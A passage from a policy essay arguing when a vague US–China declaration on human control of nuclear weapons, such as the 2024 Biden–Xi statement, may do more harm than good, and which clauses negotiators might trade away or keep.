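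If it does harm, no text can be the best result on offer. Suppose the vague statement removes one unit of danger but leads people to drop precautions that had been removing 1.5 units. The parties are then better off without it, even if they never agree on anything stronger. This is most likely in three situations:

- Legislators who hold the deciding votes on a binding law say they will wait and see how the declaration works.
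- The price of the declaration is a promise to build the weapon that a later agreement would need to limit.
- Leaders want to announce that they have solved the problem and refuse to say what the text leaves out.

None of these clearly applied to Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. People who wanted much more still valued it. In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp called it "a valuable first step", and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, treats it as only a starting point.

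A government that cannot get a good joint text can also publish its own rules on human approval and invite its rival to do the same, much as Nixon renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty. This gives up some bargaining leverage but does not require the rival's consent.

Negotiators who meet resistance should first give up the precise definition and the annual report, because these limit weapons and expose secrets. They should keep the list of gaps and the clause on domestic law, which require no change in either country's forces. A government that rejects even those two may want the declaration mainly for the reassurance it gives, and in that case its rival should be willing to end the talks without one.
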